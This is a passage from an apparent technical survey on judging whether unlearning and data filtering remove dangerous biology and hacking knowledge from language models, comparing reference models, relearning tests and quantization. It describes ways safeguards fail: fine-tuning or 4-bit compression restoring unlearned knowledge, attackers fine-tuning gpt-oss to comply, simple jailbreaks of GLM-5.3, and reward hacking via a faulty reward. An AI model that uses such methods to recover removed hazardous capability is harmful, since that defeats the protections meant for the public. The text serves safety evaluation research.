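Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair took more compute, while β mattered much less. In the language task even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60–80% as much compute, not counting the compute used to train the original model. A developer who hasn't trained anything yet would use less compute by filtering the data first, if they could label all of it.

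Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 5% on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between safety and general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little, because the repair used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, compared with 20–35% in the smaller tasks. It's therefore still unclear how much training the method would need for a large model.

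### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Often there is no R to compare with, because nobody can afford to train one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to manage without it. They point out that the time a model takes to relearn means little on its own, since nobody knows how long it should have taken. Their test uses facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events:

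1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Ask it about V.

Fine-tuning on T can't teach the model V, but it can undo a general tendency to avoid the subject, and the model's answers then reveal any facts about V that are still in the weights. A model that never had the facts would still score 25% on four-option questions, so we know R's score without training R.

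Deeb and Roger define removal by mutual information, which measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the weights would have had exactly the same distribution if it had been founded in 1949. The mutual information between the weights and the answer is then zero. If an attack on the weights can choose correctly between two equally likely answers 90% of the time, the weights contain at least 0.53 bits about the answer, out of a possible 1.

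They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using 628 questions for T and 157 for V. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. This ratio makes the methods look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts correct guesses as recovered accuracy. If the original model scores 60%, a model that knows nothing would score 25% by guessing, which gives a ratio of 42%, still far below 88%.

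The exception was a set of random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added to the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three methods, the unlearned model regained less than 35%, which is close to guessing. Facts from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Testers who plant a random code to check a claim about M may therefore get too favourable a result unless they put the code in the pretraining data.

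The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming. It can miss knowledge if the model hides each fact separately, because exposing T might then not help recover V. When Deeb and Roger tried to build such a model, fine-tuning still raised its score on hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, but a better method of hiding might succeed.

Newer methods do much better on this test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) noticed that a network's internal activations vary mainly along a few directions that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes these directions. Fine-tuning on T changes them back, which also restores V. Their method leaves the shared directions out of the unlearning objective, so more of the change affects directions specific to individual texts. The table shows scores on V for Llama 3.1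 with 8 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on T. The last column combines their method with two earlier ones.

| Subject | Original model | RMU | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Fine-tuning restored 62–90% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 9–18% of what the new combination had removed. General knowledge hardly suffered, with MMLU scores of 64–65% compared with 65.1% for the original model. These results are the best evidence so far that unlearning can remove facts instead of hiding them. However, a determined attacker may find a more effective attack than the standard fine-tuning used in this test. Deeb and Roger broke an earlier method, which was designed to resist fine-tuning, just by searching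 more widely for good training settings.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning the goal. Slow relearning is useful if it makes an attack impractical, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

### Compression to 4 bits

Some unlearning fails without any retraining, when the model is quantized. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights at lower precision, typically by rounding each 16-bit weight to one of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent. People often do this to fit a downloaded model on cheaper hardware, and it requires no knowledge of the forgotten material.

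Unlearning usually changes each weight so little that compression can undo it. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning raises a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. If this happens to nearly every weight, the compressed unlearned model is practically the same as the compressed original. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that typical changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring permitted values. At those sizes, only about 0.1–2% of the weights would round to a different value. With 8 bits the gaps are about 16 times smaller than with 4 bits, and the forgetting mostly survives, according to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026).

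*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) measured the effect against a control model. The forgotten text came from the Harry Potter books, and the score, out of 100, measures how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the original. SimNPO and NPO train a model to avoid the forgotten text. MASC, the paper's own method, stops once the forgotten words are no longer clearly the most likely.

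| Model | Before compression | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 94.0 |
| Control, retrained without the books | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| SimNPO | 0 | 71.3 |
| NPO with a penalty for other changes | 0 | 49.2 |
| MASC | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Before compression, all three unlearned models reproduced less of the books than a model that had never read them. After compression to 4 bits, two of them reproduced far more, which tests of only the uncompressed versions would have missed.

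Testers should compress the control too, since rounding the weights can change any model's score. In a separate test of facts from news articles, the control's score rose by 2.8 points when it was compressed to 4 bits, although it had never been trained on those articles. A similar rise in M's score wouldn't be evidence of recovery.

For dangerous subjects, the effect seems smaller and less consistent. Sadhu and colleagues tested six existing methods on the WMDP questions, using two models with 8 billion parameters. Compression changed the scores by between a fall of 2.7 points and a rise of 13.3, mostly by less than 6. Some of these models had lost so much general ability that their low scores meant little.

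An unlearning method can work well before a model is compressed and fail afterwards. Of the seven methods that *DurableUn* (2026) tested on facts about fictitious authors, the most effective before compression was also the most fragile at 4 bits. However, *KUDA* (2026), which changes the network's internal representations of the forgotten material, kept most of its effect at 8 and 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduces recovery by training the model until small changes to its weights no longer bring the knowledge back.

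Sadhu and colleagues solve the rounding problem more directly. They choose the parts of the network that seem most responsible for the forbidden answers and make every change there large enough to survive rounding. On the biology questions, their method lowered Llama's score from 76% to 43%, and compression lowered it further, to 39%. The forgetting survived compression, but it was incomplete, because 39% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing.

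## A base model, a smaller model or public tools as the reference

Ideally, R is a model that never had the target knowledge. Few developers have one, because making one for a large system requires another full training run. Most developers instead compare M with something they already have, such as its base model, a smaller or older model, or the models and websites that anyone can use. Passing such a comparison can mean much less than it appears to.

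### The base model

If M reveals nothing beyond its base model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added no target knowledge. The comparison doesn't cover anything M learned in pretraining. If the pretraining data included a thousand documents about nerve agents, M can pass with δ = 0 and still explain all of them.

The base model is a good reference when later training is the only concern. A bank that fine-tunes a public model on its customers' records can use the public model as R, since that model was not trained on them. A company that trains a model on chemistry problems can compare it with its base model to check whether the training taught it anything dangerous.

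A base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. The simulator may therefore need an adapter, such as a prompt laid out like an exam paper, and it may need many attempts.

### How many samples make up for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes correct answers more frequent, but researchers disagree about whether it also gives a model abilities that the base model lacks. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On mathematics problems, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on problems that a program can mark.

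The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

For example, suppose the base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, the base model's average score is 1% and the trained model's is 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model scores 92% and the trained model 50%.

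A model can also reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked some answers by hand. Among the school-level problems that the models rarely solved, the base model produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23.

We can convert such results to bits. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and M solves it 90% of the time, the ratio is 900, so M is at least log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits from the base model on that prompt. A simulator needs about 2,300 samples from the base model to succeed 90% of the time. M therefore fails the definition if the simulator gets as many attempts as the adversary, and passes if the simulator gets a few thousand times as many.

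Sampling replaces training only if the simulator can identify a correct answer among its samples. Pass@k assumes that it can, because the testers have the answer key. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried a method that needs no key. They had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and kept the most common answer, but the scores didn't improve.

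They also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker can make that many attempts against a copy of a program on their own computer, but the defenders of a live system would probably notice.

Long tasks make the difference much larger. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and M succeeds 90% of the time. If the simulator can check every step, it needs about 10,000 attempts in total. If it can check only the final result, all ten steps must succeed in a single run, which has probability 10⁻³⁰ for the base model and 35% for M, a difference of about 98 bits.

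Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can do more. In *ProRL* (2025), a team at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts the team gave it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that the right training can take a model beyond its base.

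Pass@k can't fully settle this disagreement, because no finite number of failures proves that a model will never succeed. If the base model fails 1,024 times out of 1,024, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.29% (at 95% confidence). A trained model that succeeds 90% of the time might be only 8.3 bits from the base model, or it might have an entirely new ability. The difference may not matter much for a safety claim, because an attacker who would need a billion samples is in nearly the same position as one who could never succeed.

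Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger teacher model, unlike the reinforcement learning they tested, can add abilities that the base model doesn't have. They tested fairly small models, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning, so developers can't assume that a current model has only the abilities of its base model.

### A penalty for moving away from the base model

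Developers often try to keep M close to the base model during reinforcement learning. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence between M and the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the model that maximises the reward minus this penalty. With the base model as R, it is

M(y|x) = R(y|x) × e^(reward(y)/β) / Z,

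where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer that the base model would never give stays at zero, and higher rewards make the other answers exponentially more likely.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely. This is a maximum-KL budget of 1.44/β bits. The table shows how often M would give a correct answer if correct answers earned a reward of 1 and all others earned 0.

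| β | Budget | Base model correct once in 1,000 | Base model correct once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2 bits | 13% | About 1 in 7 million |
| 0.1 | 14.4 bits | 96% | About 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.05 | 28.9 bits | Over 99.9% | 33% |

A penalty that seems large can therefore allow a very large change. The formula also describes a perfectly trained model. Real training stops short of that, so a developer has to measure the budget rather than calculate it from β.

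In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that keeping an advanced system close to a base model can't reliably control its behaviour. They consider a base model that predicts what a trusted person would do by weighing different explanations of the person's past behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, many explanations remain possible, including some that predict bad behaviour.

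For example, suppose the predictor gives a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ to the explanation "from now on, this person always does X". Its probability for any sequence of actions is at least 2⁻¹⁰ times the probability under that explanation. A system that switches to doing X therefore diverges from the predictor by at most 10 bits in total, whether it does X once or a million times. Over 1,000 actions, that averages at most 0.01 bits per action.

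The event bound still holds, but the base model's probability of the bad behaviour is higher than one might expect, so even a modest budget is enough to make that behaviour common. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove their result using algorithmic information theory, which measures a pattern's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They think 2024 systems were too weak to fail in exactly this way, although a fine-tuning experiment gave some evidence that the problem is relevant in practice.

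An earlier paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), finds a different weakness, which arises when a faulty reward is occasionally enormous. Suppose an ordinary answer earns at most 1, while a worthless trick that the base model uses once in a million answers earns 10,000 by mistake. With an average KL budget of only 0.1 bits, M can use the trick almost 1% of the time. This raises M's mean reward to more than 80, so training will favour the trick.

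### A smaller or older model

A developer may choose a smaller or older model as R because experience suggests it is too weak to be dangerous. But M is usually better at almost everything, so it tends to fail the comparison for the same reason as the model with good Finnish.

The divergence budget can't separate general skill from target knowledge. Suppose a small model names the right reagent for a synthesis once in 64 answers. One large model names it half the time because it memorised a paper on the subject. Another names it just as often without having seen the paper, because it is good enough at chemistry to work out the answer. Both are 5 bits above the small model. Removing the paper from the training data would make the first model name the reagent less often but wouldn't affect the second.

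For whole answers, general skill can swamp everything else. If M differs from R by an average of 0.1 bits per token, the divergence over a 500-token answer is 50 bits, even for a cake recipe. (The small guide models in VALID avoid this problem only because VALID can work with very large budgets.)

Testers can also compare both models on a related harmless subject. If M is 5 bits above R on nerve agents and also 5 bits above it on pesticides, the cause is probably general skill. But subtracting the pesticide gap from the nerve agent gap doesn't give a guarantee, because somebody who gets the right reagent benefits from all 5 bits, whatever their cause.

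If M passes, the result is strong, since M can then do no more than a model that is too weak to help. But testers first have to check that M isn't just refusing. On one set of long biology questions, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the experts' level of about 20%, an ability that a comparison using only the released version would have missed.

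European regulation has its own version of this comparison. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, defines a "safe reference model" separately for each kind of risk. A model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

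- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the chapter's full risk assessment, the provider judged the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
- The provider knows enough about its design, capabilities and safety measures. The chapter assumes this for a provider's own models, and for others if the provider has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
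- The provider has no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

A provider whose new model is "similarly safe or safer" than such a reference doesn't have to publish a summary of the model's report. An article on the wiki at wiki.krisyotam.com, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that the provider can skip independent outside evaluation, and that it shows similarity partly through benchmark scores.

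A safe reference model in this sense may well have the target knowledge. The chapter requires only that the model's risks be acceptable, which may depend on its safety measures. Judging by the benchmarks and other available information, a new model that passes is about as risky as an accepted one. The first condition also lets a model that was on sale before July 2025 qualify without a full assessment. The chapter's chairs name OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models the rules cover, and all three were already on the market.

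### People with only the internet

The reference can also be whatever people can already use without M. Comparing M with this reference comes closest to testing what most people mean by a model making the world more dangerous, and it requires human participants. The most thorough public example is the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without language models.

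In its ideal experiment, one group used the internet without AI. They had search engines, online textbooks and videos, and could read forums but not post in them. The researchers blocked every language model they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. Everyone had the same four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

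Random assignment serves roughly the same purpose as giving z to both A and S in the definition, since the two groups should have similar knowledge on average. The researchers also designed the test D carefully. They fixed the main measure of success in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The groups completed the core tasks at similar rates, but the trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped. They expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the actual rates were 5–7%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

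A later analysis combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. On one task, the success rates were 69% with models and 55% without. This difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. So models probably provide a modest benefit, but they are unlikely to provide a very large one on a typical task.

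With δ = 0.01, a trial would have to rule out a benefit of more than one percentage point on the core tasks. This would take about 3,000 people in each group, even if both groups did equally well, and few laboratories could run a trial that large.

The result also covers only adversaries who use the models as these participants did. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for analysis, and heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since skilled users or better software might get more help from the same models.

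The participants mostly used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the last week. The control condition is also out of date, because someone who can't use a particular company's model today still has search engines with AI summaries and can download powerful models for free.

### Models that anyone can download

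A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can therefore use existing open-weight models as R. Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and used the company's own reinforcement learning methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They then compared the resulting model with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a version of o3 trained to comply with every request.

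In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss usually scored at least as high as any other open-weight model, but its lead was often small or zero. On four outside tests, it scored about 3–5 points higher on average than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. It did worse than o3 in hacking and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of dangerous capability in biology without substantially advancing what was already possible.

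They fine-tuned only gpt-oss. In the definition's terms, the adversary had millions of dollars for training and the simulator had none. This makes the comparison stricter, because if the fine-tuned gpt-oss does no better than a rival model that wasn't fine-tuned, it would presumably do no better than one that was. Where gpt-oss did better, we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if the rival were given the same training.

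On one test, finding the mistake in an unpublished laboratory procedure, gpt-oss did significantly better than the models it was compared with, even before the extra training. It therefore reveals something beyond each of those models, and whether that is acceptable depends on δ.

On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, but it was not always the same model. Comparing gpt-oss with the best of these models on each test is like letting a developer pick a different simulator for each exam question. The comparison is fair if an attacker could easily tell which public model to use for which task. Otherwise, it makes the public reference look better than it is.

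### How fast the public reference moves

A claim that M reveals nothing beyond public models needs a date, because public models keep improving. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

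The research group Epoch AI uses its own indices. Its *Open-weight models* lists estimates for general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives one for hacking.

| Source | Date | Subject | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
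| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The gap seems to be wider in hacking than in general ability, so a developer should measure it in the subject the claim is about. The gap also depends on the attacker's hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card catch up with the leading models within a year.

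Hacking also shows how quickly the result of a comparison can change. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. About five months later, Anthropic's researchers found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*). In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

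In April, Mythos Preview would clearly have failed a comparison with public models. By late September it would have come much closer to passing, although it hadn't changed. Defenders had those five months to find and fix weaknesses, so a developer can't justify an early release just by predicting that public models will soon catch up.

### Small steps that add up

Replacing the reference with each new model lets small differences accumulate. Suppose the first reference gives a workable recipe once in 10,000 answers, and a developer allows every new model 3 bits, or a factor of 8, beyond the one before. The first new model can give the recipe in 8 answers out of 10,000. If it becomes the reference, the next model can give it in 64, and the one after that in 512, or more than 5%. Each model stays within 3 bits of its own reference, but the third can be 9 bits beyond the original one. A fourth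 model could give the recipe 41% of the time.

The developer can avoid this by comparing every model with the first reference, which keeps the limit at 8 in 10,000. But the gap in general skill between that reference and newer models then grows. Restricting the comparison to the target knowledge reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The EU's chapter limits this kind of drift by requiring a full risk assessment before a newer model can serve as a reference. However, a similarly safe model may skip outside evaluation, so it seems possible that outside evaluators would test only the earliest models in a chain. Drift can also happen within a single training run. *ProRL* periodically replaced the reference in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained, so the penalty no longer limited the total distance from the base model.

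With public references, drift can happen even if every developer is careful. Suppose somebody publishes a model every three months that is 3 bits beyond the best existing one. After a year, public models could be 4,096 times as likely to give the recipe, and nobody can recall weights already downloaded. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds to existing models. An absolute limit on how often any published model may give a workable recipe would not change with each release.

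## A model trained without the domain as the reference

A base model, a smaller model and public models may all have some of the target knowledge, so comparing M with any of them can't support the claim that M lacks it altogether. That claim requires R to be a domain-ablated model, one whose developer kept the whole subject out of the training data or removed the part of the network that learned it.

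According to *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", the forgotten data is still influencing M if M has a capability after unlearning that R lacks. If R has the capability too, there is no reason for unlearning to suppress it. The paper says researchers should state where their reference came from, and use the strongest reasonable substitute if they can't feasibly retrain.

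### What the remaining data teaches

Even a perfect filter doesn't make R completely ignorant of the missing subject. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories from 48 categories and left some categories out. They then measured how much of its training an unfiltered model needed to predict stories from a missing category as well as the filtered model did. For stories about deadlines, it needed 65%. Most of what helps a small model predict such a story can therefore be learned from stories in other categories.

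The figure falls as models get larger. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to each subject.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can also develop dangerous capabilities by combining harmless data that a filter correctly kept.

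M may reveal whatever R infers from the remaining data, so that data works like a leakage function. If R infers the right reagent from ordinary chemistry in 10% of its answers, M can name it about 10% of the time and still pass. A more capable R would probably infer more from the same data, so an M that passes against it could be more dangerous. Passing certifies that M gained nothing from the documents left out of R's training, but not that M is safe.

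### Filtering documents and words

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. Their subject was the biology covered by the WMDP questions. The full filter works in stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searches the training data for these terms. About 92% of the documents don't contain enough of them to raise suspicion and go straight into the training set.
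3. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges to be about the subject.

Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A strict version skipped the classifier and dropped every suspicious document, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining data. A weaker version used the classifier only in a final phase of training on selected text, where the classifier reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

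Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

The filtered models also withstood about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a network's internal activations on dangerous material.

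An attacker could afford the computation, which took only 17 hours on two graphics cards. The documents may be a bigger obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless.

In a test with 1,000 questions, the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a paper's abstract that contained the answer. This is a weakness of filtering as a safeguard, but it doesn't make a filtered model a worse reference, because R gets the same prompt as M.

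Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence on an ordinary page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models scored around chance.

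Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models. The filtered models were also harder to retrain than one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. At 1.8 billion parameters, the best token-filtered model needed 13 times as many medical tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an unfiltered one.

### Keeping a subject in a removable part of the network

Filtering produces only the model without the knowledge, so a developer who also wants one with it has to do more training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) get both models from one training run with selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of the network for the target subject, and documents on that subject can change only the reserved weights. They switch these weights off for some documents on other subjects, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.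 The remaining documents train the whole network as usual. Setting the reserved weights to zero after training gives the model without the knowledge.

The method was tested on English Wikipedia, using a model with 254 million parameters and biology as the target. The version without biology needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. The method took about 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

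Roland and colleagues give each restricted subject its own module, which the developer can switch on or off. Their main test used a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced a general model and four versions that each add one subject, whereas filtering the training data would need five runs. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering, although the two largest sizes had only one run each.

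Despite this resemblance, such a model is a weaker candidate for R than a filtered one. In the 800-million-parameter test, each batch of restricted documents also had a 50% chance of changing the shared weights. In selective gradient masking, the reserved weights help process most ordinary documents, and this affects how the shared weights change. In both cases, the weights that remain depend partly on the restricted documents. Only experiments can show how little this matters, and they require at least one properly filtered model for comparison.

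In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply their method, REX, to a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small subnetworks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to every layer, trains the model to send dangerous material to them, and then deletes them. On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, the WMDP biology score fell only from 83.2% to 62.9% after the deletion. A round of RMU lowered it to 32.4%. The MMLU score for general knowledge fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly because of biology and health questions.

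Jin and colleagues emphasise that 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning raised the biology score only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for RMU alone. To get this result, the developer has to put the deleted experts back before fine-tuning and remove them again afterwards, which somebody who downloads the public version can't do. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the version without the extra experts directly, its score rose to 63.0%, even though the fine-tuning data left out the life sciences. Unrelated text had no such effect on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Much of the knowledge was therefore probably still in Qwen's remaining weights, so the REX model is a reasonable candidate for M but a poor choice for R.

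All of these experiments used stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, and most used models far smaller than current ones.

| Source | Largest model | Subject removed | Did the model train on the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | WMDP biology | Only through filter errors |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Only through filter errors |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology on Wikipedia | Yes, mainly in weights set to zero later |
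| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, hacking, nuclear physics, Lisp | Yes, partly in shared weights |
| Jin and colleagues | At least 35 billion | WMDP biology and hacking | Yes, before REX began |

### Where the subject ends

Nerve agents share some of their chemistry with pesticides, so whoever builds the filter has to decide how much of that shared chemistry to remove. Suppose a developer trains two reference models, the first on data from which a narrow filter has removed documents about nerve agents, and the second on data from which a broad filter has also removed documents about pesticides and related compounds. The test D prompts a model for one step of a synthesis, and δ is 0.05.

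| Model | Correct answers | M's lead | Result for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 12% | | |
| R with the narrow filter | 11% | 1 point | Passes |
| R with the broad filter | 2% | 10 points | Fails |

Both results are correct. M gained almost nothing from documents about nerve agents themselves, but it can do much more than a model that knows nothing about the wider field. A developer who wants to show that certain documents had no effect on M needs the narrow reference. The broad reference is better for judging whether M helps people who have no access to the field's literature.

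Shilov and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia with a narrow filter, which removed only biology, and another with a broad filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The first model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, and the second needed 92 million. An M that needed 88 million would be harder to teach than the first reference and easier to teach than the second, although differences this small could be due to chance.

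A broad filter also removes harmless skills, so M may fail for the same reason as the model with good Finnish. Deleting parts of a network can have the same effect. Jin and colleagues also tested Intern-S2. The version without the extra experts scored 68% on ten biology and health subjects, while a version treated only with RMU scored 86%. On all other subjects, the two versions scored about a point apart.

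Filters also usually check whether a text is about the subject, when what matters is whether it improves a model's dangerous abilities. Rathi and Radford point out that some text may improve medical ability without containing medical knowledge, and their filter would not remove it.

O'Brien and colleagues avoided having to define the domain's boundary by adopting an existing benchmark. A developer who makes a claim about M can't do that, and could also be tempted to pick whichever reference gives the better result. Publishing the filter's rules before testing M would help, as would reporting results against both a narrow and a broad reference, if the developer can afford both.

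### When the filter makes mistakes

If the filter removes too much, R becomes too weak and M may fail unfairly. If it misses documents, R learns some of the target knowledge and M can pass despite having the same knowledge. The second mistake is worse for safety because the difference between M and R does not reveal it.

According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents about its target subject, but only 44% of the documents it flags are about that subject. For every 10,000 dangerous documents, it would miss 200 and remove about 12,500 harmless ones. If 1,000 documents describe the same synthesis, about 20 would remain, which might be enough for a model to learn it. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

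Rathi and Radford also added random errors to their filter's labels. When the filter was fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it somewhat weakens the model's other abilities. They warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the trend of filtering working better as models get larger.

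Removable modules work better than filtering when some labels are missing. Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data and treated the rest as ordinary text when filtering. The filtered model predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training. With removable modules, the figure was 60%. Once a module specialises in a subject, unlabelled documents on that subject seem to change mostly the module rather than the shared weights.

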